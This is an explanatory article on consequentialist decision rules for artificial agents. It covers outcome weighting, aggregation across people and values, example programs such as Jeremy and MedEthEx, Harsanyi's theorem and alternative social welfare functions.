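# Consequentialist decision rules for artificial agents: weighing outcomes, ranking options and choosing sequences of actions

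## From a moral theory to a rule a machine can run

Consequentialism is a family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something connected with it, such as a general rule requiring acts of its kind. On this view, a promise made last week matters only because of what will happen if the agent breaks it. Deontological theories hold that some feature of the act itself can determine whether it is right, so a lie may be wrong even when it would do the most good.

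Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form between 1789 and 1907. They held that an act is right if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, with everyone's pleasure and pain counting equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven claims inside this theory, most of them logically independent. A theorist can still judge acts by their consequences while rejecting the claim that only pleasure counts, that only the best act is right, or that an outcome's value is the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers can leave such questions open for a long time, but writing a program that adds up pleasures requires settling several of them.

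Act consequentialism judges each act by its own consequences. Rule consequentialism judges an act by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. The two can give different verdicts on a theft that would feed a starving child. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) point out in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* that a rule against stealing, once adopted, forbids even a theft that does more good than harm. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, suspects that the rule version is untenable for a related reason: it could tell an agent to follow the best set of rules even when nobody else follows them and the result is a disaster. The act version is also simpler to program, because it needs predictions about one act in one situation and not about what would happen if a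 whole population accepted a rule.

### The good and the right

"Judge acts by their outcomes" is too incomplete to be a theory because it doesn't specify which outcomes are good. Philosophers therefore distinguish a theory of the good, which specifies which outcomes are good and how good they are, from a theory of the right, which determines which acts are permissible. A consequentialist theory of the right needs the values from a theory of the good to determine this.

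The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately absurd example of a consequentialist theory, that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. A machine could follow this theory without making a logical error. Its faults all lie in its theory of the good. More serious candidates for the good include pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences and respect for rights. Railton prefers a weighted list (happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty), and suggests that the right act is the one that contributes most to the weighted sum in the long run. This is close to a formula, but he did not mean that anyone should calculate it before acting.

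### A standard for acts and a way of choosing them

Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that nobody could use it, because it seems to require the agent to trace every consequence of every available act, for every person, for all time. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, answered that the complaint confuses two things a moral theory might offer: an account of what makes acts right (a criterion of rightness) and a method for choosing an act (a decision procedure).

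The Polish version of his article, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), examines three forms of the complaint. The first is that calculating takes time, so someone who calmly compares the merits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has in effect chosen not to rescue him. The second is a regress. An agent who must choose between A and B can also choose to calculate first, which is a further act, C. Deciding whether to do C also takes thought, which is another act, D, and so on without end. The third comes from the philosopher R. B. Brandt, who imagined a Frenchman in wartime England when the government has asked everyone to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly everyone will comply, so if he heats his own room to 70°F, the war will go no worse and one person will be warmer. If everyone in England reasoned this way, England would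 lose the war.

Bales gives all three arguments the same reply. Even if each one works, it shows only that estimating and comparing consequences is a poor way to find the right act. It doesn't refute the claim that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Similarly, a man who stopped to apply Newton's laws at the window of a burning building would die in the fire, but that doesn't make the laws useless.

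Railton called the two positions subjective and objective consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism tells the agent to work out which available act would most promote the good, and to try to do it. Objective consequentialism says that an act is right if it would in fact most promote the good, however the agent came to choose it. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" accepts the objective view and cultivates whatever habits of decision serve it best. Such a person escapes the regress because it is often best not to ask how long to deliberate, and to rely instead on a settled disposition to give weightier choices more time. (Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes this kind of view as "indirect utilitarianism".) Someone who has learned to rush to help in emergencies will sometimes make mistakes that a moment's thought would have prevented. Railton accepts that these acts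 are wrong by the objective criterion, even if no better disposition was available.

Opponents object that a moral theory loses its force if its followers ignore it whenever they make a decision. The usual answer is that people still use the theory's criterion to compare and revise their decision procedures. This is slightly strained for a human being, because the same person has to apply the criterion when assessing procedures and ignore it when deciding. With machines, the two jobs are ordinarily separate, since the designer uses the criterion to compare candidate programs and the machine runs the one the designer picked.

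The machine needs that procedure even if objective consequentialism is true. The criterion refers to what would in fact happen, and no program has that among its inputs. It has a model, some data and a limited time before it must act. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) accordingly words the utilitarian principle in terms of belief. An agent satisfies it only if it can rationally believe that its action creates at least as much utility as any ethical action available in the same circumstances. An agent that reasoned well from good evidence and was unlucky has then done nothing wrong. (The word "ethical" matters too: alternatives that fail the other moral tests drop out before anyone compares utilities.)

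A consequentialist theory can recommend a decision procedure other than calculating consequences. Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* argues that consequentialists should prescribe a procedure dominated by rules. A program that predicts outcomes, adds up their value and picks the best option is therefore one candidate among several, and has to be justified by its results. Some of Railton's reasons against constant calculation, such as shortage of time and bad predictions, also apply to software. Others probably do not. For example, his timid employee, who will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, has no obvious counterpart in software.

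### Five parts and the simplest complete rule

Suppose the designer decides that the machine should calculate. The program then needs five things.

1. The options. Railton counts an act as available if the agent would succeed in performing it if he tried. A machine compares only the options on its list, so a designer who leaves a good one off may make a bad one permissible.
2. A model of what each option leads to. This part is about facts, and Berreby and colleagues keep it free of ethics altogether.
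3. Weights for outcomes, positive for good and negative for bad. Here the theory of the good enters.
4. A way of aggregating the weights, so that an option with many consequences ends up with one value, or at least a place in a ranking.
5. A rule of choice, which turns those values into a verdict on each option. This is the theory of the right in its narrowest form.

The simplest complete rule fills the last two places with a sum and a comparison. Let A be the set of options, C(a) the consequences that the model predicts for option a, and w(c) the weight of consequence c. Then:

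V(a) = Σ w(c), summed over every c in C(a)

Option a is permissible if and only if A contains no option b with V(b) > V(a).

The wording of the second line matters when acts tie for best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a right act as one that produces more net good than any alternative, so if two acts tie for best, neither is right. Bales's definition requires only that the act's utility be no less than that of any alternative, so both are right. The machine rule follows Bales with good reason, since under the stricter definition a program would sometimes have no permissible action to return.

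Berreby and colleagues tested their version on the case of a doctor who must choose between three experimental treatments, each with known results for 100 patients. They gave the doctor two theories of the good in turn. The first is based on helpfulness, so a cure counts +1, a death −1 and an unchanged patient 0. The second is based on the right to life, and any event that affects people without violating that right counts as good, so cured and unchanged patients both score +1. With equal weights for all patients, the sums are as follows.

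| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | V, by helpfulness | V, by right to life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The rule permits only Gamma on the first theory and only Alpha on the second, although the patients, the predictions and the rule of choice are the same in both columns. A designer can also hold the weights fixed and change the theory of the right. If the rule forbids only treatments with negative value, then both Beta and Gamma are permissible by helpfulness, since Beta is no longer compared with the other treatments.

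### Three ways of writing the parts down

Berreby and colleagues wrote their rule as a logic program in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states rules and a solver works out which conclusions they support. They model the world with the Event Calculus, a logic of what events make true and for how long. A fluent is a fact that can change over time, and most fluents persist until an event ends them. An event has preconditions, which are fluents that must hold before it can occur, and effects, which are fluents that it starts or ends. Actions are events that occur when their preconditions hold and the agent performs them, while automatic events occur as soon as their preconditions hold.

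The program compares options by simulating each action separately from the same starting facts. Giving Beta at time 0 produces a positive impact on 30 patients and a negative impact on 25, and these fluents trigger two automatic events, one that cures the 30 and one that kills the 25. An event is a consequence of an action if a chain of effects and preconditions leads from the action to the event. The program adds up the weights of each action's consequences and marks an action impermissible if another has a greater sum. Every other action is permissible by default. Each simulation contains only one action, and Berreby and colleagues left plans of several actions to future work.

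Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, has a standard form for such plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) uses a planning task ⟨V, A, s₀, s⋆⟩, where V is a finite set of true-or-false variables (unrelated to the value V(a) above), A is a set of actions, s₀ is the initial state and s⋆ is the goal condition. A fact is a variable or its negation. An action is a pair ⟨pre, eff⟩. The agent can apply it in any state where the precondition pre holds, and the effect eff describes what the action changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can apply in order from s₀ to reach a state satisfying s⋆.

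A utility function u assigns a number to every action and every fact. A consequentialist ignores the numbers on actions and values a plan by the sum of u over the facts that hold in its final state. If "medicine delivered" has utility 3, "vase broken" has −1 and all other facts have 0, a plan that ends with both is worth 2. The options are whole plans that reach the goal, so the goal narrows the choice before any moral weighing begins. For the rule that chooses among these plans, *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) describes an approach by Felix Lindner and colleagues, who write each moral principle as a logical formula and check mechanically whether a given plan satisfies it.

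A planning task of this kind assumes that each action has one known result. A Markov decision process (MDP) drops the assumption. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a number for each such step, the reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) fits act utilitarianism into this kind of frame with a judgement function J(s, a, s′), which states the utility gained or lost in each transition. The value of an action in a state is then an expected utility:

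Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · [J(s, a, s′) + W(s′)], summed over every s′ in S

where W(s′) is a baseline utility for the state reached. The consequences that carry weight are now the steps along the way. A vase that the robot breaks and then mends leaves no trace in the final state of a plan, but both steps can count in an MDP.

Because actions in an MDP can have chance outcomes, the agent chooses a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. A policy is a rule π that gives an action π(s) for every state s. If a robot carrying a glass to a table drops it, a fixed plan whose next action is "put the glass down" no longer applies, but a policy still gives an action for the state in which the glass is on the floor.

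## Giving a consequence a weight

A rule that adds up weights needs someone to supply them. Bentham wanted to measure pleasure and pain directly. According to Lander University's notes on his calculus, he held that the value of a pleasure "considered by itself" depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that performs a simplified version of his calculus. According to their project website, Machine Ethics, the program dates to a 2004 workshop.

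Jeremy follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which applies the classic theory to single acts and goes by the pleasure they are likely to bring. The full formula for an action is:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over every person affected

The action with the highest total is right, and ties count as right, as they do for Bales. Jeremy itself leaves out duration. For each person and each action, the user picks one of five descriptions, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", which the program turns into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2. The user also picks one of three likelihoods, which become 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products. (Multiplying by a probability makes the total an expected value, which needs a defence of its own.)

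Suppose a care home can pay for either a concert or a repair to the heating in a cold lounge, and the choice affects only two residents, Ruth and Omar. Ruth loves concerts, but Omar may find the noise annoying.

| Action | Person | Intensity | Probability | Hours | Product without hours | Product with hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | Ruth | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Concert | Omar | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
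| Repair | Ruth | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Repair | Omar | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |

The concert wins by 1.1 to 1.0 if duration is left out, but the repair wins by 10 to 2.2 if it is included. Jeremy's answer is also sensitive to the number chosen for "very pleasurable". If that number were 1.8 instead of 2, the concert would score 0.94 and lose.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that a machine with the same data a person would need can follow this theory at least as well as a person can, because it calculates strictly, is impartial and can consider every possible action. Most of the difficulty lies in getting that data, since someone still has to give Jeremy an estimate of how much Omar will mind the noise.

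### People, groups and values

Jeremy recognises one good, pleasure. Berreby and colleagues wanted a program that could work with several, so their scheme has a slot for what they call a modality, which is either a value (such as helpfulness) or a right (such as the right to life). The weight of an event e is:

w(e) = Σ n·g·m over its good effects − Σ n·g·m over its bad effects

Here n is the number of people affected, g is the weight of the group they belong to, and m is the weight of the modality at stake. Suppose a robot pushes through a queue of six people to return a dropped wallet to its owner. If helpfulness has weight 10, politeness has weight 1 and everyone's group weight is 1, returning the wallet is worth 10 and pushing through the queue is worth −6, so the total is 4. With twelve people in the queue, the total is −2.

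Multiplying g by m gives the modalities the same relative importance for every group. Berreby and colleagues mention a case where this looks wrong, in which autonomy might be essential for adults and safety for children. A program could handle it by storing a separate weight for each pair of group and modality, but then someone would have to choose many more numbers.

Their three experimental treatments show how much depends on the theory of the good that feeds this formula. Gamma came first and Alpha last by helpfulness, and the right to life reversed that order. (Berreby and colleagues print only the verdicts for the right-to-life version, but the totals of 60, 50 and 40 follow from their code.)

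The reason for the reversal is easy to see in symbols. Let c, d and u be the numbers of patients cured, dead and unchanged, with c + d + u = 100. On the helpfulness version:

V = c − d

On the right-to-life version, a patient who survives uncured counts the same as one who is cured:

V = c + u − d = 100 − 2d

The ranking now depends only on the number of deaths. Alpha kills 20 patients, Beta 25 and Gamma 30, so Alpha ranks first and Gamma last. The two versions give opposite orders because the treatments that cure more people also kill more.

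The two versions differ only in x, the weight of an unchanged patient. In the program, an event can promote a value, go against it or do neither, but it cannot be neutral towards a right. The total is c − d + xu, where x is 0 for helpfulness and 1 for the right to life. Gamma is best when x is below 5/9 and Alpha is best when x is above it. Beta is never best.

Setting x to 1 has the odd effect of raising the score for every patient the doctor treats and doesn't kill, even if the treatment does nothing. Giving all 100 patients an inert pill would score 100, more than any of the real treatments. Giving them nothing at all would score 0, because no event would have affected anyone, yet the patients would fare equally well in both cases.

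### What the numbers have to mean

Whether it makes sense to add two numbers depends on what they measure. Some features of a measurement scale reflect facts about the things measured, while others are conventions, such as where zero lies or how big a unit is. Three kinds of scale matter here.

| Scale | Example | Changes that lose no information | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Any change that keeps the order | Saying which of two things is greater |
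| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Comparing differences, taking averages |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive number | Adding, and saying "twice as much" |

A conclusion is safe only if it still holds after every change listed in the third column. For example, we can't conclude that a runner who comes second took twice as long as the winner, because the two places could equally well be numbered 1 and 50.

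The simplest rule needs more than ordinal weights. Nearly everyone agrees that a cure is better than no change and that no change is better than death. The weights 1, 0 and −1 fit that order and give Gamma the highest total. The weights 1, 0 and −5 also fit it, but they give Alpha the highest total, at −85, compared with −95 for Beta and −100 for Gamma. To choose between Alpha and Gamma, someone must decide how many cures make up for one death. Gamma scores higher than Alpha if that number is less than 3.5.

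Berreby and colleagues run into this problem with the weights of modalities. They leave the measurement scale "unfixed" and let a designer define it by preference, giving the preferred modality the greater weight. Suppose a doctor values both helpfulness and the right to life, but puts life first. If helpfulness has weight 1 and life has weight 1.1, the totals for treatments Alpha, Beta and Gamma are 61, 60 and 64. If life has weight 2 instead, they are 115, 105 and 100. Both settings fit the doctor's preference, but Gamma ranks first under one and Alpha under the other.

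An interval scale is enough to rank these three treatments, but only because each one goes to 100 patients. Adding 1 to the weight of every outcome adds 100 to every total and doesn't change the order. Now suppose the doctor has only enough Gamma for 50 patients, of whom 25 will recover, 15 will die and 10 will stay as they are. Gamma scores 10, and giving Beta to 100 patients scores 5. If the doctor adds 1 to every weight, Gamma scores 60 and Beta scores 105, so Beta now ranks first.

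Either of two changes would solve this problem. The doctor can count the same people under every option, so that Gamma's total includes the 50 who don't get it as unchanged patients. Gamma then scores higher, 10 to 5 on the old weights and 110 to 105 on the new ones. Or the designer can define zero, for instance as the person being no better or worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The right-to-life version does neither, which is why the inert pill scored 100.

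Jeremy's user only picked words from an ordered list, and the programmer set the distances between them. The codes are used as if they were on a ratio scale, so one very pleasurable experience is worth exactly two somewhat pleasurable ones, and in the full formula an hour of the first is worth two hours of the second. The choice between the concert and the repair depended on one of the programmer's distances.

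Some designers avoid putting numbers on things that seem too different to compare. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, imagine a military drone that can either shield civilians from a missile and be destroyed, or continue its mission and destroy a launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. They think comparing the number of civilians with the price of the factory is irrelevant. Instead, they sort facts into "fields", here humans and goods, and rank the fields. If humans rank above goods, the drone should shield the civilians. Without a ranking of fields, their utilitarian test can't distinguish between the two decisions.

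This method needs only ordinal information, which is an advantage when nobody can defend a particular exchange rate. But any fact in the higher field then beats any fact in the lower one, however small or large they are, so a bruised civilian outweighs the factory. Bonnemains and colleagues admit that this could lead to questionable conclusions. Rankings also give no obvious way to combine several considerations on the same side. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit make this objection in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* to an earlier logic of reasons that represents their weights by a partial order (one that may leave some pairs unranked).

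### Adding one person's good to another's

Even a perfect ratio scale for each person would not be enough to add their pleasures together, because the size of each person's unit is a convention. Suppose that Ruth's numbers correctly record how her own pleasures compare with each other, and that Omar's do the same for his. If the programmer multiplies all of Omar's numbers by 3, every comparison among his pleasures stays the same. But if we ignore duration, the concert now scores 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1 and the repair scores 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the verdict changes.

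Adding up consequences across people therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim about how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss. If every option affects the same people, only their units need to match, because shifting one person's zero point adds the same amount to every option's total, so the ranking stays the same. According to the notes from Lander University, the main problem for Bentham's calculus is making this comparison with cardinal measurement, where the distances between numbers are meaningful, rather than ordinal measurement.

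Jeremy handles the problem by stipulation, giving "very pleasurable" a value of 2 for everyone, even if Ruth uses the phrase for a cup of tea and Omar saves it for the birth of a grandchild. The medical example makes the same kind of comparison, but less visibly, because it counts cures and deaths rather than feelings. The illness is harrowing and some patients presumably suffer more from it than others, yet the rule still lets one person's cure offset one other person's death.

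### Weights on groups of people

The group weight g is the most contentious number in the scheme. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children may matter more than saving adults, and that harming healthy people may matter more than harming patients in decline. If a child has weight 3 and an adult has weight 1, saving two children (6) outranks saving five adults (5). Whoever sets these weights makes that choice for every doctor who uses the program, including those who would have refused to make it.

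Bonnemains and colleagues assume that all human lives are equal. They call this a strong assumption and say they make it to avoid further ethical worries about comparing the value of lives. It is probably the safest default for a public system. But setting g to 1 throughout is still a choice of weights, and someone who thinks the two children should come first will object to it.

The categories used to describe outcomes can distort their weighting before anyone chooses a number. The Moral Machine is an MIT website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. Its scenarios describe people as young or old, athletic or obese, law-abiding or not. Bonnemains and colleagues object that this categorisation biases the visitors' choices. A visitor who would never have considered a pedestrian's body size must choose between an obese pedestrian and an athletic one,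 and the choice then looks like a view about obese people.

The best reply is that a formal model lets people find the subjective parts and argue about them. Bonnemains and colleagues make this case for their own model after listing the places where the designer's opinions enter it, including the choice of facts, which of them are positive, and the ranking of fields. The weight of 3 for a child is on one line of a program. Anyone can read it, change it and run the program again, and simple arithmetic shows that the verdict flips when the weight falls below 2.5. A hospital committee could usefully discuss whether 2.5 is too high, which would be much harder to do with one doctor's intuition.

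Berreby and colleagues' program treats an event that affects people as respecting a right unless a line of code states that the event violates it. If the programmer forgets that line, the program counts the violation as a good consequence. The table of weights still looks sensible, so it does not help a reader of the code find the omission.

### Where the weights come from

The designer can set the weights directly, as in Jeremy's codes and the medical example. This is quick and open to inspection, but it relies on the judgement of one person or a small team. Other projects infer the weights from people's judgements about cases.

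After Jeremy, Anderson and colleagues turned to theories with several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. They argue that most ethicists reject hedonistic act utilitarianism because it can permit the violation of one person's rights for a greater total of pleasure. Their program MedEthEx covers one kind of dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each option from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy.

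In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. He understands what he is refusing. The antibiotic would probably prevent some complications, none of them severe. Accepting his decision scores +2 for autonomy, −1 for avoiding harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again to change his mind scores −1, +1 and +1. Medical ethicists would say that the doctor should accept his decision.

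The scoring allows 18 cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of lost benefit, and a decision that is or isn't fully autonomous. The researchers gave the program the right answer to four of them, and it learned a principle that also gives the right answer in the other 14. The principle is to challenge the patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit.

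The program did not learn weights. Anderson and colleagues write that linear weights on the duties are not expressive enough, and two of their own training cases bear this out. In one, a patient refuses on religious grounds an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the doctor should accept. Accepting beats trying again by 3 points on autonomy and loses by 4 points on each of the other duties. In the other, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer, and the doctor should try again. Trying again wins by 2 points on harm and on benefit, and loses by 2 on autonomy. Let h, b and a be the weights of avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. The two answers require:

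3a > 4h + 4b

2h + 2b > 2a

The first line makes a greater than h + b and the second makes it smaller. No positive weights satisfy both.

The fault lies in the scale, not the adding. The codes put a fully autonomous decision (+2) just one step above a partly autonomous one (+1), whereas the ethicists treat full autonomy as decisive. The scores from −2 to +2 were ordinal, so the equal steps between them don't measure differences in importance. If a fully autonomous decision scores +8 and the weights are h = 1.25, b = 0.75 and a = 1, a weighted sum gives the right answer in all 18 cases, but choosing +8 required already knowing the answers.

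Anderson and Anderson say that if two dilemmas have identical scores but ethicists give them different answers, either someone has overlooked a relevant feature or the scale is too coarse and needs more levels. When the ethicists disagree with each other, the Andersons advise that machines should probably keep out of that area altogether.

Alcaraz and colleagues estimate the weights of reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. Act utilitarianism fits this framework if the reasons are an action's consequences and the weights are how serious those consequences are. In their running example, you promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake (weight 2) and you would enjoy it (2), so eating it scores 4. Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy today and doesn't deserve a reward (3 against), so giving it to her scores 2. Then your mother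 releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and your niece turns out to be sorry, which reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Eating the cake now scores 2 and giving it away scores 4.

The researchers searched for weights like these with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm keeps ten candidate lists of weights between 0 and 5. A list's fitness is the number of training cases in which its weights yield exactly the right set of permissible options. Fitter lists are more likely to survive, some pairs of lists swap parts, and random changes to single weights keep the search from getting stuck. The researchers ran the algorithm for 100 generations.

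Alcaraz and colleagues had no human judgements to train on, so they generated their data by computer. A program built a random network of reasons and modifiers with hidden weights, drew 500 cases from it with five options each, and worked out the right answers. The algorithm trained on 200 cases and predicted the answers to the other 300. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations in the network, and more than 80% of the time with 100. They also tried four formulas for how modifiers change a weight, training on data from one formula while predicting with another. Average accuracy stayed between 90% and 96%. In a third experiment, they gave each training case up to a 40% chance of having its right answer replaced with a random one. Accuracy still averaged over 90%.

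That last result is suspiciously good, so the researchers looked for an explanation. They set every weight to 2.5, with no learning, and still got between 62% and 73% of the cases right, depending on the formula. Knowing which facts count, and on which side, was often enough to get a case right. They estimated that good weights contribute around 30 to 40 percentage points, but subtracting their average constant-weight scores from their average trained scores gives 22 to 28 points.

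The choice of weights can still matter. In a random network, one option will often have more reasons in its favor than any other, and almost any weights will then rank it first. But in the case of the three treatments, everyone agrees on the facts and on which of them are good or bad, so the answer depends entirely on the weights. People are likely to want a machine's help with cases like this.

The experiments also leave open whether human moral judgements have weights to find. The made-up data was generated by a weighted sum, so a search for weighted sums was bound to suit it. MedEthEx used real ethicists' answers, and a weighted sum fitted them only after a change to the scale. The method of Alcaraz and colleagues could make that change by giving full autonomy its own weight, but experts would first have to list it as a separate reason.

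## Combining weights across people and values

Once a program has weights on a common scale, it can calculate how good each option is for each person. This produces a list of numbers for every option. The easiest way to rank the options is to add up each list and compare the totals.

Adding assumes that everyone's units are comparable, which Jeremy's designers stipulated. It also assumes anonymity, meaning that it doesn't matter who gets which result, so (9, 1) is as good as (1, 9). Berreby and colleagues drop this assumption whenever two groups have different weights. Finally, adding assumes that a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss to another. If a robot's action makes Omar lose 100 units and Ruth gain 101, the total goes up by 1.

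Utilitarians took a long time to defend summing across people. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone affected, but never justified doing so. Economists later replaced the sum with the more general social welfare function, which can be any mathematical function that ranks states of society. John Harsanyi argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that this function should be a sum.

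### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument uses gambles to measure utility. Suppose a patient would rather be cured than stay ill, and would rather stay ill than die. If a cure has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the utility of staying ill is the chance of a cure that would make a gamble between cure and death exactly as good for the patient as staying ill for certain. If that chance is 80%, staying ill has utility 0.8.

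Numbers found this way are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, named after the two founders of game theory. The utility of a gamble is then its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. It covers every pair of gambles and has no cycles. Mixing the same third prospect into two gambles doesn't change which is better, and no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed.
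2. The moral ranking of gambles obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the ex ante Pareto principle, where "ex ante" means "before anyone knows how the gamble turns out".

None of the premises mentions adding. Yet together they imply that the moral value W of any gamble p is a weighted sum of its utilities for the n people, with positive weights:

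W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. Let Ruth and Omar each have a utility scale that starts at 0, and let the outcome (0, 0) have moral value 0. Now compare two bets on a fair coin. In one, heads gives Ruth r and Omar o, and tails gives them both 0. In the other, heads gives Ruth r and Omar 0, while tails gives Ruth 0 and Omar o. Ruth has a half chance of r in both bets and Omar has a half chance of o, so the bets are equally good for each of them. By the Pareto principle, they are also equally good morally. Expected utility then gives:

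½W(r, o) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(r, 0) + ½W(0, o)

and therefore W(r, o) = W(r, 0) + W(0, o). When only Ruth's result varies, the moral ranking has to agree with hers, so W(r, 0) is her utility times a constant. The same goes for Omar, and the result is a weighted sum.

The weights can differ between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make them equal by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The theorem also allows the weights to change whenever anyone's preferences change. Mongin (1994) ruled this out by restating the theorem for all possible sets of preferences at once.

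### Objections to the premises and the conclusion

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities needn't measure well-being, because they only represent how people rank gambles. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people at 5 have the same total well-being as one at 10 and one at 0, but their utilities add up to about 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the other pair. Maximising total utility would then give extra weight to people who are badly off, as prioritarianism recommends. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with this view as well as with utilitarianism.

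Harsanyi dismissed the distinction between utility and welfare as a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves sees some merit in this. On her account, "well-being" had no precise scale until decision theory supplied one, much as "twice the size" is vague for boxes until someone says whether it means length or volume. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead assume that a utilitarian ranking of sure outcomes extends to a ranking of gambles that meets Harsanyi's conditions, and show that the theorem's sum is then a weighted version of the utilitarian one. This should reassure people who already add up well-being when outcomes are certain, but it gives prioritarians no reason to do so.

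Sen is right about what the theorem proves, but even without Harsanyi's reading, it ties a designer's attitude to inequality to an attitude to risk. A designer who takes square roots to protect the worse off must also hold that 5 units for certain are better for a person than a coin flip between 10 and nothing. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what a friendly AI should maximise, argues that anyone who wants to add a term for equality should probably give it up, because the axioms are more trustworthy than the intuition favouring equality. That conclusion may be too quick, because the intuition could be about well-being, in which case the square root already accommodates it.

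Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise that the moral ranking obeys expected utility theory. If two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, we could give it to the first person or flip a coin. If giving it to the first person, (1, 0), is exactly as good as giving it to the second, (0, 1), the theory implies that the coin flip is exactly as good as either, since the average of two equal values is that same value. Many people think the coin flip is better because it is fairer. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote the judge at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

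One reply is that a society that values the coin flip would want to flip again as soon as the coin landed, and would never hand over the good. Harsanyi added that accidents of birth have already put everyone through a lottery, and he saw no reason why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer. Epstein and Segal answer that once one person has won the first flip fairly, the two no longer have equal claims to the good, so a second flip would be unfair. They accept that nature's lottery can make an artificial one unnecessary, but not that lotteries have no value. When they replace Harsanyi's premise with weaker ones that favour the coin flip, the welfare function becomes quadratic in people's utilities.

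The Pareto premise can give bad results when people disagree about the facts. Suppose Ruth gains 20 units from a bet if it rains and loses 25 if it doesn't, and Omar's payoffs are the reverse. Ruth thinks rain is 60% likely and Omar thinks it is 40% likely. Each expects to gain 2, so the premise favours the bet, although together they will lose 5 whatever the weather. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, call this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". They also present Mongin's theorem that if two people who agree on at least one comparison differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no moral ranking can satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. A machine can avoid these problems by using its own forecast for everyone and applying the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, but it will then sometimes refuse people something they all want.

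### Other welfare functions

Suppose option X gives two people (9, 1) and option Y gives them (4, 5).

| Rule | What it maximises | X | Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total utility | 10 | 9 | X |
| Average | Total divided by number of people | 5 | 4.5 | X |
| Maximin | The lowest utility | 1 | 4 | Y |
| Leximin | The lowest utility, then the next lowest if there is a tie | 1, then 9 | 4, then 5 | Y |
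| Nash product | All the utilities multiplied together | 9 | 20 | Y |
| Priority-weighted sum | Here, the sum of the square roots | 4 | 4.24 | Y |

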